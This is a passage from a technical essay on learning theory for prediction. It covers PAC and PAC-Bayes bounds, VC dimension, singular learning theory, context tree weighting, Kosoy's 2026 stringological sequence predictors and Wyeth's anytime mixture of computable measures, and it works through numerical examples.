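For a rule with a weight of 2^−20, the number of examples needed is again 338. A rule with a weight of one half needs only 74, and one with a weight of 2^−100 needs 1,447. A prior can therefore replace the count of rules, and it also works for infinite lists, which a count can't handle. The guarantee doesn't depend on anyone believing the prior, because the proof only requires that the weights are fixed in advance and add up to at most one. The quantity log₂(1/w), which is 20 bits for the first rule, is also the most by which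 a mixture's total log loss can exceed that of the hypothesis with weight w.

Usually no rule is perfect. For that case, Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives a version that holds for all rules at once with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/w) + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2m)

A margin of 5 per cent now takes 3,372 examples for a weight of 2^−20, ten times as many as before. A single mistake rules out a supposedly perfect rule, but distinguishing an error rate of 20 per cent from one of 25 per cent takes a lot of data.

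### VC dimension

Some infinite classes are learnable without any weights. Suppose each rule labels a photograph "seabass" if the object's size is at least some threshold, and that some threshold between 0 and 1 is perfect. The learner sets its threshold at the size of the smallest seabass in the sample, so it errs only on fish whose size lies between the true threshold and its own. This region can contain more than 5 per cent of all photographs only if all m examples missed it, which has a probability below e^(−0.05m). Sixty examples are therefore enough to keep the error to at most 5 per cent with probability above 95 per cent, although there are infinitely many thresholds.

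Vapnik and Chervonenkis found the general reason. A class *shatters* a set of points if, for every way of labelling them, some rule in the class produces those labels. The class's VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold labels a small fish "seabass" and a bigger one "not seabass". Lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3, because they can produce every labelling of a triangle's three corners, but any four points have some labelling that no line produces.

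A class of functions can have infinite VC dimension even if it has only one adjustable parameter. Sterkenburg mentions Vapnik's example of sine curves that differ only in frequency. With a high enough frequency, one can fit any labels on suitably placed points, however many there are.

By the fundamental theorem of statistical learning theory, a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension d is finite. Returning a rule with the lowest training error is then enough to learn the class. When no rule is perfect, the number of examples needed is (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², up to constant factors.

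### When the data are not independent

Online learning theory drops the assumption of independence. The learner predicts one item at a time and receives the right answer after each prediction. The theorems, including the mixture bound, limit the learner's regret against the best hypothesis in the class.

A learner with 2^20 rules, one of them perfect, can predict by majority vote at each step and then cross out every rule that was wrong. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining rules, so the learner makes at most 20 mistakes in any order of the data, even one chosen by an opponent. If the items are independent, the learner's expected error averages at most 5 per cent over its first 400 predictions. The 400 is close to 338, but it applies to the average error over the run, while the 338 applies to the error of the final rule, with 95 per cent confidence.

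For the size thresholds, however, sixty random examples suffice, but an opponent who chooses the examples can make the learner wrong every time, no matter how many it sees. The opponent shows the learner a fish of size 0.5 and declares its answer wrong, whatever it was. The opponent then keeps doing this, each time with a size in the middle of the range where the threshold could still be. Some threshold is always consistent with all the labels given so far. Researchers use a different measure for online classification, the Littlestone dimension, which is infinite for thresholds.

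### PAC-Bayes

Theorems called PAC-Bayes bounds connect the two approaches explicitly. David McAllester proved the first of them in the late 1990s. Let P be a prior over the hypotheses, fixed before the data arrive, and let Q be any other set of weights, which may depend on the data. In a common modern form, the theorem guarantees that with a probability of at least 1 − δ over m independent examples, for every Q at once,

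average true error ≤ average training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) ÷ 2m)

Both averages use the weights Q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P), measures how much Q differs from the prior P. It is the average under Q of the logarithm of the ratio of each hypothesis's weight in Q to its weight in P.

If Q puts all its weight on one rule, the divergence is ln(1/w), and the theorem gives nearly the same bound as Wilson's formula. Spreading the weight over many good rules reduces the divergence and tightens the bound. Suppose that 1,024 of the 2^20 rules fit all 3,372 examples equally well. The bound on the true error is 5.7 per cent for any one of them, but 4.7 per cent for a rule drawn at random from all 1,024, because the divergence is ten bits smaller. Wilson describes this as recovering bits that would otherwise be used to specify the exact rule.

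Bayes' rule solves a very similar problem. The Bayesian posterior is the Q that minimizes the sum of KL(Q‖P) and the hypotheses' log loss on the data, averaged under Q. The minimum equals the Bayesian mixture's log loss. For the three coins after eight tosses, the posterior's average loss is 5.50 bits and its divergence from the prior is 1.10 bits, which add up to the mixture's 6.60 bits. So a Bayesian learner also trades fit against distance from the prior, but it measures fit in log loss, while PAC-Bayes bounds mostly concern other losses.

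| | PAC learning | Online Bayesian mixture | PAC-Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Independent examples from one unknown source | Any sequence | Independent examples from one unknown source |
| Promise | With high probability, a true error close to the best in the class | Always, a total log loss close to each hypothesis's | With high probability, a limit on true error in terms of training error |
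| Complexity | Number of hypotheses, or VC dimension | Logarithm of 1/w | Divergence from the prior |
| Computing time | Part of Valiant's definition, but left out of the statistical theory | Left out | Left out |

### No free lunch, and Occam's razor

None of these theorems determines which hypotheses a builder should use. Suppose there are 1,000 photographs, all equally likely, and someone labels each by tossing a coin. A learner that receives 100 examples can only guess the labels of the other 900 or more, so its true error averages at least 45 per cent over all labellings. Its error must therefore be at least 45 per cent on some labelling. Another learner that always returns that labelling would make no mistakes on it. This is a simple case of the no-free-lunch theorem: every learner fails in some situation where another succeeds.

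Rathmanner and Hutter objected to averaging over all data sets, but their objection doesn't affect this version, which uses the average only to prove that a bad case exists. A Solomonoff prior doesn't rule out the bad case. A random labelling of 1,000 photographs takes about 1,000 bits to describe, so the prior gives it a weight of about 2^−1000. With that weight, the bound from 100 examples is far above 100 per cent error.

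In an earlier paper, also titled *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg (2023) explains how general guarantees can coexist with this. The rule "minimise training error" needs a hypothesis class before it is a complete learner. Its guarantee is relative to that class, which may not contain a good hypothesis. Sterkenburg considers this acceptable because every inquiry starts from assumptions, and learning theory can still show how to proceed from them.

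He then argues that the theory partly justifies Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. The PAC guarantee requires a class with a finite VC dimension, and a smaller dimension gives a stronger guarantee, which is a reason to keep the class simple. But the simplicity is that of the class as a whole, so a small class of long, convoluted formulas gets the same guarantee as an equally small class of short ones. Judea Pearl made this point in 1978, when he remarked that his results would have been identical for any other set of hypotheses of the same size.

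The weighted bound poses a problem for builders who use learning theory to justify a prior over programs, because it holds equally well for a prior that favours long programs, as long as the builder fixes that prior before seeing the data. A short program gets a better bound only because the builder gave it more weight.

Many practical classes are too rich for a single useful guarantee, so the 2026 paper also considers *structural risk minimization*. In this method, the learner divides a large class into subclasses and adds to the training error a penalty that grows with the VC dimension of the subclass. Sterkenburg considers 100 nested subclasses with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. If the best rule is in subclass 25, the margin in the guarantee is about 56 per cent of what it would be without the division. If the best rule appears only in subclass 100, the margin is about 2 per cent larger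 than without the division. The division can therefore shrink the margin a lot when the order happens to suit the problem, at the risk of a slight increase when it doesn't. The subclass of the rule the learner selects also gives some indication of whether the order suited the problem.

He acknowledges a gap in his argument. He proves that minimising training error alone cannot give such guarantees for a class of infinite VC dimension, but he doesn't prove that every successful method must trade fit for simplicity. Even so, his argument seems to be the best defence of a simplicity prior that learning theory offers, because it doesn't require the world to be simple. But it only supports having some order of preference, not a particular one such as program length on a given machine.

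### The case that Bayes could absorb the rest

*Paradigms for computation* makes the more ambitious claim that Bayesian theory will absorb computational learning theory. PAC-Bayes is evidence for this claim, since it uses a prior to do much of what the older theory does by counting hypotheses. Neural networks provide further support, because the older measures of complexity fail badly on them.

In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained networks on images with random labels, and the networks fitted the labels perfectly. A class that can fit any labels on its training set has a VC dimension at least as large as the training set, so the VC bound is useless. Yet similar networks do well on new images when the labels are real. In *Deep learning* (2021), Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin call this benign overfitting. Their working hypothesis was that the training algorithm favours some of the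 many networks that fit the data perfectly.

Wilson argues that none of this is peculiar to neural networks. He fits data with a polynomial of degree 150 and penalises the coefficients of higher powers more heavily. When the data are simple, the fitted curve is simple, because the penalty keeps the coefficients of high powers small unless the data require them. When the data are pure noise, the same model fits the noise exactly. The penalty works like the negative logarithm of a prior that favours low powers without excluding any. In another test, on three problems of different complexity, a penalised polynomial of degree 15 did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of degree 15 for every size of training set.

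Wilson also reports that a Gaussian process reproduces Zhang and colleagues' result on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. A Gaussian process is a Bayesian model with an explicit prior over functions. The model fits wrong labels perfectly and still predicts reasonably well. For builders this is probably the most encouraging result in the paper, because someone wrote down the prior that produces the supposedly mysterious behaviour.

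A prior can also give numerical bounds for trained networks. One chooses a compression method in advance and gives more weight to networks with shorter compressed files. Suppose a network with a million 32-bit parameters is trained on 1.2 million photographs. Without compression, the margin in Wilson's bound is about 3, which is uninformative because the error cannot exceed 1. If the network compresses to 100,000 bits, the margin falls to 0.17. The true error is then at most 17 percentage points above the compressed network's training error, which is a loose but informative bound.

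Researchers have extended such bounds to language models with billions of parameters. Wilson cites 2025 work by Finzi and colleagues that he considers consistent with the observed relation between model size, data and loss. So Wyeth and the commenter under his post were too pessimistic about proven guarantees for large networks. But the new bounds cover only the average loss on text from the same source as the training data, not what the model learns from its context after training.

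The bounds show that a compressible network with a low training error will do well on new data, but they don't explain why training finds a compressible network. As Wilson notes, one can evaluate the bound with any prior, including one that played no part in the training. Explaining why training succeeds would require showing that the training algorithm behaves as if it used a particular prior.

Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning*, propose a more thorough replacement. They object that PAC bounds must hold for every source. A label that depends on one of a thousand inputs should be easier to learn than one that depends on all of them, but a bound that uses only the VC dimension is the same in both cases. They therefore assume that the true hypothesis is drawn from the prior and calculate the average performance of an ideal Bayesian learner.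 Over T predictions, the learner's expected excess log loss per prediction is exactly the mutual information between the hypothesis and the data, divided by T. Mutual information measures how much the data reveal about the hypothesis.

This information cannot exceed the entropy of the prior, which is the average of log₂(1/w). For 2^20 equally weighted hypotheses, the entropy is 20 bits. If the prior puts half its weight on one hypothesis and spreads the rest evenly, the entropy is about 11 bits, so the guarantee is nearly twice as good. But the guarantee is an average over worlds drawn from the prior. If the true hypothesis is one of the unlikely ones, the limit is 21 bits.

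### Where the claim fails so far

The size thresholds show one gap. If we divide the range of sizes into a million short intervals, any prior gives at least one of them a weight of a millionth or less. Suppose the true threshold lies inside this interval, and half of all photographs show fish whose size is at its lower end and the other half show fish whose size is at its upper end. Any Q with a true error of at most 5 per cent must then put at least 90 per cent of its weight inside the interval, so its divergence from the prior is at least 12. With shorter intervals, the divergence can be arbitrarily large, which makes the PAC-Bayes bound useless even though 60 examples are still enough.

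A Bayesian learner with an even prior would do well here, because a few examples would rule out the thresholds that don't fit, though the prior isn't enough to prove the guarantee. Builders could answer that such a source is far-fetched and that priors exist to express this kind of judgement. But the classical guarantee holds without any such judgement, so a Bayesian theory that needs one doesn't yet cover it. Builders could also use the VC theorem for their Bayesian learner, which seems sensible, but the guarantee would then come from classical theory rather than from the prior.

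When every hypothesis is false, Bayes' rule can also favour a hypothesis that leads to more mistakes. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and the learner has two hypotheses, one putting the chance of heads at 99 per cent and the other at 45 per cent. A learner that minimises training error soon chooses the first, always guesses heads and is wrong 40 per cent of the time. Bayes' rule favours the second because its log loss is lower, at 1.04 bits per toss against 2.67, so a learner that follows the rule will guess tails and be wrong 60 per cent of the time. The learner could instead weight hypotheses by their number of mistakes, which PAC-Bayes theorems allow, but it would then no longer follow Bayes' rule.

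The most serious gap is computing time. Valiant's definition requires a learner that runs reasonably fast, whereas Bayes' rule defines the ideal prediction however long it takes to compute. Jeon and Van Roy deliberately leave out computation, following Claude Shannon, who first worked out what was possible in communication and left practical methods for later. They point to experiments suggesting that ordinary neural-network training comes close to the limits they derive. But a theory without running times can at most subsume statistical learning theory, and Wyeth's claim is about *computational* learning theory. Builders would need a computable prior that favours simplicity, under which both the best plan and the learner's regret can be calculated in time polynomial in the length of the description. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI),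 lists this as a new question on which AISI knows of no earlier work.

Wyeth himself thinks it unclear whether a Bayesian approach can improve on the existing account of how language models learn from their training text, and that seems fair. PAC-Bayes has made priors a standard tool of learning theory, but learning theorists use them to prove statements about sources they know nothing about, which falls short of replacing their theory.

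### Is a good prior enough?

Commenters on Kosoy's original research agenda debated a related choice. Kosoy wanted regret bounds, so that an agent would do well in every environment of some broad class. A critic proposed something closer to AIXI, in which people specify one good prior and accept an agent that does well on average under it, without a guarantee for each environment. The critic thought learning theory might help people choose the prior, but didn't expect it to produce an algorithm that anyone would be happy to trust with big decisions.

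Kosoy replied that an intelligent agent's success in the actual world must not be a coincidence. An agent with a simple prior can fail badly there. For example, if the agent thinks lifting its left arm could plausibly send it to hell, it will never lift the arm and never find out otherwise. Kosoy also thought that some optimism is part of rationality, since the first people to experiment with electricity didn't know enough physics to rule out disaster. The critic answered that evolution selects the priors that work from among many, so the success of animals is no coincidence either. The participants seemed to agree that the question of why any simple prior should work so well in this universe still needs an answer, and that Bayesian theory alone doesn't provide one for agents with limited computing power.

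The two positions are fairly close for pure prediction. A mixture has both a fixed prior and a regret bound against every hypothesis with positive weight, because it receives the next observation whatever it predicted. The disagreement matters once the learner acts, because its actions then determine which observations it gets.

### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, also applies Bayesian mathematics to learning, but people use it to understand neural networks, not to replace them. It starts from the network's architecture and a prior over its parameters. The central quantity is the free energy F, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the Bayesian mixture over all parameter settings gives to the data. In other words, it is the mixture's total log loss. For a large number n of examples, and under technical conditions,

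F ≈ nL + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n

with a remainder that doesn't grow with n. L is the average log loss of the best parameter setting on the data. The number λ is the learning coefficient, and m, its multiplicity, is a whole number that is often 1.

The learning coefficient λ measures how fast the total prior weight of near-best settings shrinks as the allowed gap between their expected loss and the best one narrows. Halving a small gap divides that weight by about 2^λ, so a small λ means that many settings do nearly as well as the best one. In an ordinary statistical model with d parameters, λ is d/2. A coin with an unknown bias has one parameter, so λ is 1/2. The mixture over all biases therefore typically loses about 5 bits more than the best bias in a thousand tosses, which is half the worst-case limit of 10.

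Neural networks are different because many parameter settings produce the same function. In a very small network, the output might depend only on the product of two parameters, a × b. If the right product is zero, every setting with a = 0 or b = 0 gives the right output, and λ is 1/2 instead of the usual 1 for two parameters. In a large network, λ can be far below half the number of parameters. Since λ determines the penalty in the formula, the posterior favours regions where many settings do equally well. This would bias learning towards simple functions, even though no designer specified that bias.

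The commenter under *Paradigms for computation* who called the existing bounds vacuous disclaims expertise, but suspects the bounds are vacuous partly because computational learning theory hasn't absorbed these ideas and concentrates on the worst case. That's reasonable, but the formula describes a Bayesian posterior with a lot of data, and in practice people train a single network by gradient descent. Researchers address this by estimating a *local* learning coefficient near the trained network. AISI lists as an open problem whether such measurements during training can predict sudden changes in a model's abilities or honesty.

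A 2025 method by Baker and colleagues measures *susceptibilities*, which describe how a part of the network would respond, under the local posterior, to a small change in the mix of training data. In a transformer with about three million parameters, the pattern of responses separated components that continue a repeated passage from those that rely on common short phrases. AISI asks whether susceptibilities could also show which change in the training data would produce a desired change in behaviour.

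## Making the algorithm fast enough to run

Neither the mixture bound nor PAC-Bayes limits how long a learner takes to compute a prediction. The universal mixture becomes computable if we use only programs of up to, say, 100 bits and stop each one after a million steps. But that still leaves about 10³⁰ programs to run, and a result from cryptography suggests that no shortcut will work for all of them.

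### What no fast learner can predict

A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a long sequence of digits. It is secure if no polynomial-time test can distinguish its output from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage. Polynomial time here means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the seed's length.

A learner that could predict a pseudorandom generator's output could also be used to distinguish that output from real coin tosses, by counting its correct guesses. Any learner guesses about half of real coin tosses correctly, so a clearly higher score would show that the sequence came from the generator. If secure generators exist, no polynomial-time learner can predict every sequence that polynomial-time programs produce.

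If the seed has 128 bits, there are 2¹²⁸ possible sequences, and a mixture that weights them equally makes at most 128 wrong guesses. A fast learner would get about 500,000 of the first million digits wrong. Little more than 128 digits are usually enough to identify the seed, but as far as anyone knows, finding it requires trying a large share of the possible seeds. At 10¹⁸ seeds a second, trying them all would take about ten trillion years.

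This is worse for builders than Putnam's argument. Putnam's opponent has to run the learner to defeat it, so the opponent always needs more time than the learner. A generator needs no information about the learner and defeats learners that run much longer than it does.

Most cryptographers believe that secure generators exist, but nobody has proved it, and a proof would also settle whether P equals NP. Their existence wouldn't show that ordinary data are hard to predict, since nobody designed English prose to hide its patterns. Still, a builder has to compromise by narrowing the hypothesis class, keeping a universal class and accepting convergence at an unknown rate, or approximating the mixture.

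Generators are also useful for testing learners. With a 10-bit seed, a computer can run the exact mixture over all 1,024 sequences, and this mixture loses at most 10 bits in total. If a learner handles 10-bit seeds but loses a full bit on every digit with 40-bit seeds, it probably lacks computing power, because the same data would be enough for an exact mixture.

### Context tree weighting

Context tree weighting narrows the class to sources in which the chance of the next digit depends only on the last few digits. Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published it in 1995. This description follows *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011), which adapted the method for use in an agent.

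The recent digits that determine a prediction are its context, and their number can vary. If the last digit is 1, for example, it might be enough, while if it is 0, the digit before it might matter too. The contexts can be represented by a tree whose root stands for no context. The root's two branches stand for a last digit of 0 or 1, and further branches stand for earlier digits. Wherever the tree stops branching, the model treats the digits that follow that context as tosses of a single coin with an unknown bias.

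The learner has to learn both the biases and the shape of the tree. For each bias it uses the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) estimate. If a context has been followed by a zeros and b ones, then

chance that the next digit is 1 = (b + ½) ÷ (a + b + 1)

This resembles Laplace's rule but comes from a prior that favours biases near 0 and 1, so its predictions move towards 0 or 1 faster. After three ones and no zeros, it gives the next digit a 7/8 probability of being a one, where Laplace's rule gives 4/5. The KT probability of all the digits that have followed a context is the product of these predictions.

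To learn the shape, the learner stores a second number at each node, the weighted probability. At the maximum depth D, this is simply the KT probability. At every other node it is

½ × KT probability + ½ × (weighted probability of one branch × weighted probability of the other)

The first half covers trees that stop at this node, and the second half covers trees that split there.

Suppose D is 1 and the learner reads 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, preceded by a 0. The root covers all six digits, three ones and three zeros, so its KT probability is 0.0049. The branch for "last digit 0" contains only the three ones, and the branch for "last digit 1" contains only the three zeros. Each branch has a KT probability of 0.3125, and the product of the two is 0.0977. The weighted probability at the root is the average of 0.0049 and 0.0977, or 0.0513.

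| Digits read | If the tree stops at the root | If it splits | Mixture | Weight on splitting | Predicted chance that the next digit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.1250 | 0.2500 | 0.1875 | 67% | 67% |
| Four | 0.0234 | 0.1406 | 0.0820 | 86% | 79% |
| Six | 0.0049 | 0.0977 | 0.0513 | 95% | 86% |

With greater depth, the same rule averages over many trees at once. For depth 2, let R be the KT probability at the root, A and B those of its two branches, A₁ and A₂ those of the branches below A, and B₁ and B₂ those of the branches below B. The weighted probability at the root is

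½R + ½(½A + ½A₁A₂)(½B + ½B₁B₂) = ½R + ⅛AB + ⅛AB₁B₂ + ⅛A₁A₂B + ⅛A₁A₂B₁B₂

The right-hand side has one term for each of the five possible trees, and the prior weights add up to one. The formula therefore computes the exact Bayesian mixture without listing the trees, using a prior that tends to favour small trees.

A new digit changes the counts only at the D + 1 nodes on the path from the root to the current context, so the time per digit is proportional to D. At depth 20, the algorithm updates 21 nodes per digit, even though the number of trees in the mixture is more than 185,000 decimal digits long. Memory use is also modest at that depth, at most about two million nodes however long the sequence is.

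The mixture bound applies in full, with each tree as a hypothesis, because the algorithm computes the mixture exactly. Each KT estimate adds at most ½ log₂ n + 1 bits for a context that has occurred n times. For the depth-1 tree and a thousand digits, 500 in each context, the bound is about 12 bits. The learner's loss on a thousand alternating digits is 11.6 bits.

The class is still narrow, especially for deterministic sequences. If the last D digits fully determine the next one, the sequence must eventually become periodic, because there are only 2^D possible contexts and one must recur. Eventually periodic sequences are the only deterministic ones such a learner can fully master.

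A context tree of fixed depth cannot fully predict the Thue–Morse sequence, 0110100110010110…, even though the sequence follows a simple rule. Each digit is 1 if its position, counted from zero and written in binary, has an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. After the context 01, the next digit is 0 half the time and 1 half the time. In the long run, a tree of depth 2 loses two thirds of a bit per digit. A tree of depth 4 loses half as much, but no finite depth brings the loss to zero. In a test, if the loss per digit levels off and falls again only when the builder increases the depth, the pattern extends beyond the tree's contexts.

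### Kosoy's sequence predictors

Kosoy published three papers in 2026 on predictors for sequences like this one, drawing on stringology, the study of algorithms on strings of symbols. In *Stringological sequence prediction I*, from March, Kosoy (2026) observes that few known algorithms are fast, have strong mistake bounds and also become nearly perfect on rich classes of deterministic sequences. Solomonoff's predictor isn't computable, context trees often handle only the periodic sequences among deterministic ones, and deep learning lacks strong proven bounds.

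Her learners output a single symbol instead of a probability, and she counts their mistakes. She uses a measure of the sequence's complexity in place of a Bayesian prior. She calls a learner *statistically efficient* if its mistakes are at most proportional to the complexity, apart from factors of log n, where n is the length of the sequence. It is *computationally efficient* if the information it stores is at most polynomial in the complexity and log n, and each step takes time polynomial in the amount stored. Such a learner's total running time is almost proportional to n on a sequence whose complexity grows only as a power of log n.

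She also proves which measures allow statistical efficiency. The logarithm of the number of sequences with complexity up to m must be at most proportional to m, again apart from logarithmic factors. This is the familiar log N bound for N hypotheses, and it ignores running time. The papers are mainly about finding measures that also have a fast algorithm.

#### Part I: repeated stretches

The simplest measure is *automaticity*, the size of the smallest finite automaton that can read a position's digits in some base k and output the symbol at that position. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. For Thue–Morse in base 2, two states are enough, one for an even number of ones so far and one for an odd number.

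The algorithm for this measure divides the sequence into blocks of length k, k², k³ and so on, and keeps a dictionary of the distinct blocks of each length. It stores each block as k pointers to smaller blocks. To predict a symbol, it finds the known blocks that fit the current unfinished block and takes a vote among them. The Thue–Morse sequence has only two distinct blocks of each length, so the dictionaries for a million digits have fewer than 40 entries in total. But the builder must choose k in advance, and a sequence that is simple for one value of k can be complex for another.

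Kosoy's second algorithm in the paper, Lempel-Ziv Plurality (LZP), doesn't require choosing a base. It uses LZ77, a compression method from 1977 that divides a sequence into *factors*, each of which is either a new symbol or the longest possible copy of a string that starts earlier in the sequence. The sequence's complexity is the number of factors. For example, LZ77 divides the start of the Thue–Morse sequence into 0 | 1 | 1 | 01 | 0 | 0110 | 010.

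LZP predicts as follows:

1. Take the current, unfinished factor.
2. Find every earlier place where the same symbols occurred.
3. Let each place vote for the symbol that came next there, and predict the winner.
4. When the true symbol arrives, drop the places that were wrong. If none are left, start a new factor.

After the eight digits 01101001, the current factor is 01. It occurred twice before, followed once by 1 and once by 0, so the vote is tied. The ninth digit is 1, so only the occurrence followed by 1 still votes. It correctly predicts a 0, then wrongly predicts a 1, and a new factor begins.

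There are fewer than n voters, and each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so LZP makes at most log₂ n mistakes per factor, plus one for the factor's first symbol. With m factors, the total is at most m(1 + log₂ n). The first million digits of the Thue–Morse sequence have 40 factors, so LZP makes at most 837 mistakes on them, fewer than one per thousand digits.

LZP can store the list of factors instead of the history. It uses a compressed index, which Dominik Kempa and Tomasz Kociumaka published in 2023, to count the votes without unpacking the list.

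The vote within a factor can be read as Bayesian, although Kosoy doesn't present it this way. Each hypothesis is that the current stretch copies what followed a particular earlier position. All hypotheses start with equal weight, and a wrong prediction reduces a hypothesis's weight to zero. LZP predicts the symbol with the most total weight.

#### Part II: interleaved patterns

An automaton can also read a position's digits from right to left. In base 2, the last digit determines whether the position is even or odd, and the last two digits determine its remainder after division by four. The automaton can therefore describe patterns in interleaved subsequences, such as every second or every fourth symbol, instead of in consecutive blocks. *Stringological sequence prediction II* (Kosoy, 2026) gives an algorithm for this case that tracks which interleaved subsequences have been identical so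 far.

The paper also introduces a measure without a base, *arithmetic repetition complexity*, which is the size of the smallest set of equations that determines the sequence. An equation can specify one symbol or set two evenly spaced subsequences equal. For example, one equation can state that the symbols at positions 100, 102, 104 and so on repeat those at positions 0, 1, 2 and so on. LZP might find no long copy there because other symbols come between the repeated ones. The new measure is never larger than the number of LZ77 factors, so any sequence that is simple for LZP is also simple by this measure.

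The algorithm for this measure makes at most on the order of m log n mistakes and runs in polynomial time. But Kosoy has no useful bound on how much the algorithm must store, so it may slow down as the sequence grows, even if the pattern is simple. She leaves open whether a better algorithm exists.

#### Part III: less expressive but faster

*Stringological sequence prediction III* (Kosoy, September 2026) restricts the class to get the memory bound back. The sequences in it come from *layered zipline programs*. Such a program builds a sequence by interleaving shorter ones, which it builds from still shorter ones, and so on. It splits all sequences in a layer into the same number of parts, which must be on a list R chosen in advance. The complexity is the largest number of distinct sequences in any layer.

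The learner isn't given the sequence of numbers from R that the layers use, so it combines the predictions of many possible sequences in a weighted vote. If R contains 2 and 3, each step that uses a 2 has a weight of 0.58 and each step that uses a 3 has a weight of 0.42. Kosoy's proof treats these weights as a prior over the sequences.

The table gives the bounds up to constant factors, for a fixed alphabet, base and list R.

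| Algorithm | What makes a sequence simple | Mistakes | Information stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block dictionaries (part I) | Small automaton, digits read left to right | m log(m + 1) (log n)² | m log(m + 1) log n |
| LZP (part I) | Few LZ77 factors | m log n | m log n |
| Subsequence tables (part II) | Small automaton, digits read right to left | m log(m + 1) log n | m (log n)² |
| Equation learner (part II) | Few equations | m log n | No useful bound |
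| Weighted paths (part III) | Few distinct sequences per layer | m log(m + 1) (log n)² | m (log n)^(number of entries in R + 1) |

The exponent in the last row is a serious limitation. Part of the bound limits how many different spacings between positions the learner has to track. For a million digits and R = {2, 3}, this limit is about 500. If R contains the first five primes, the limit is over eight million, which is more than the number of digits, so the guarantee would be worthless even though the true number of spacings would be much lower.

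#### What is missing before real data

The papers' main theorems are about exact patterns, but real data contain noise. Suppose 1 per cent of the digits in a million-digit Thue–Morse sequence are flipped at random. The noise adds about 0.08 bits of information per digit, and by a standard estimate the number of LZ77 factors rises from 40 to at least roughly 4,000. LZP's mistake bound is then about 85,000, whereas someone who knew the rule would make 10,000 mistakes. LZP must also store about a hundred times as many factors, which slows it down.

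A version for real data would need to output probabilities and separate noise from pattern, as context trees do. The measures may also not suit the data. Kosoy argues that a general-purpose predictor must rely on properties that are common in many domains, and she suggests hierarchical structure as one. This seems reasonable for text or music, but long copies and evenly spaced subsequences are a small part of what people mean by structure. A pseudorandom sequence must have many LZ77 factors, since LZP would otherwise break the generator.

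AI models wrote most of the technical text in parts I and III from Kosoy's notes, including some of the proof details. She reviewed all of it and takes responsibility for its correctness.

LZP has the practical advantage that its list of factors always gives the current value of m, so a builder can compute the mistake bound during a run. If m grows almost as fast as the data, the builder will see the guarantee becoming useless.

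### Mixing all computable measures

An alternative to narrowing the class is to use an *anytime* algorithm, which always has an answer and keeps revising it. The answers converge to the right value, but the algorithm cannot compute how close its current answer is. An anytime algorithm can approximate the predictions of the Solomonoff prior in this sense.

Wyeth (2026), in *An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures*, does the same for a mixture of all computable probability measures, meaning all computable ways of giving probabilities to sequences. The Solomonoff prior also includes programs that may stop printing, so its probabilities for the next digit can add up to less than one. Marcus Hutter and Andrej Muchnik defined a mixture of the computable measures in *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences* (2004) and called it incomputable. Wyeth reports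 that they conjectured it had no anytime algorithm. In his post, which is not peer-reviewed, he gives an algorithm that he worked out with Aram Ebtekar and Hutter, and proves that it works for a mixture of all the computable measures with weights he chose. Hutter and Muchnik's version uses different weights and rescales the result. Wyeth expects a modified algorithm to work for it, but leaves the careful check as an exercise.

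The difficulty is that no program can determine which other programs compute probability measures. Wyeth avoids this by turning every program into a measure:

1. Ask the program for the probabilities of more and more strings, each to within a stated margin of error. Limit its running time, and raise the limit at each stage.
2. Check that the answers are consistent. The probabilities of 10 and 11, for example, must add up to that of 1.
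3. Stop adding answers at the first inconsistency, or at the first question the program fails to answer in time. Unanswered questions get another chance at the next stage, but an inconsistency is final.
4. Use a fixed rule to choose one measure that fits the answers collected so far.

Suppose a program outputs bounds of 0.6 and 0.8 on the probability that the first digit is 0, and a later output contradicts them. The rule gives as much probability as possible to the strings that come first in alphabetical order, so it turns the program into the measure that gives 0.8 to 000… and 0.2 to 1000…. A program that already computes a measure stays unchanged in the limit. A broken program gets stuck after finitely many answers, but the rule still turns those answers into a computable measure. The mixture gives each of these measures a positive weight, and the weights add up to one.

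Wyeth doesn't state a running time, and Putnam's argument rules out any computable formula for the time needed to reach a given accuracy. If there were one, the mixture would be computable, and some program could then output a sequence that the mixture predicts wrongly at every step. That is a contradiction, because the mixture includes that sequence as a hypothesis and so can make only finitely many mistakes on it.

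The result is therefore more useful to theorists than to people building algorithms. It gives theorists a universal prior made of ordinary probability measures and weakens the case that Solomonoff's is the only natural choice. But Wyeth notes that the Solomonoff prior has a lower log loss on some infinite sequences. One way to test an anytime algorithm would be to compare its predictions before and after doubling the computing time. A large change would show that the predictions hadn't converged, but even if they changed little, they could still change later, for instance when a slow program produces output.

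Logical induction, another design of this kind, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published it in 2016. The algorithm sets prices for the statements, as in a betting market, so that no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. This condition implies that the probabilities converge, become consistent with one another, and eventually reflect any pattern that a fast program could exploit. Unlike the universal mixtures, the algorithm computes each day's prices in a finite time. But its brute-force search against a growing list of traders is far too slow for practical use, and there is no useful bound on how long the probabilities take to reflect these patterns.

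### Sampling and variational approximation

Most Bayesian software approximates the mixture. One family of methods draws a manageable number of hypotheses at random and averages their predictions. Suppose the true hypothesis has a prior weight of one in a million. An exact mixture loses at most 20 bits more than that hypothesis, but a thousand draws from the prior have only a 0.1 per cent chance of including it. In nearly every run, the learner gives the true hypothesis no weight, and the learner's excess loss can grow for as long as data arrive.

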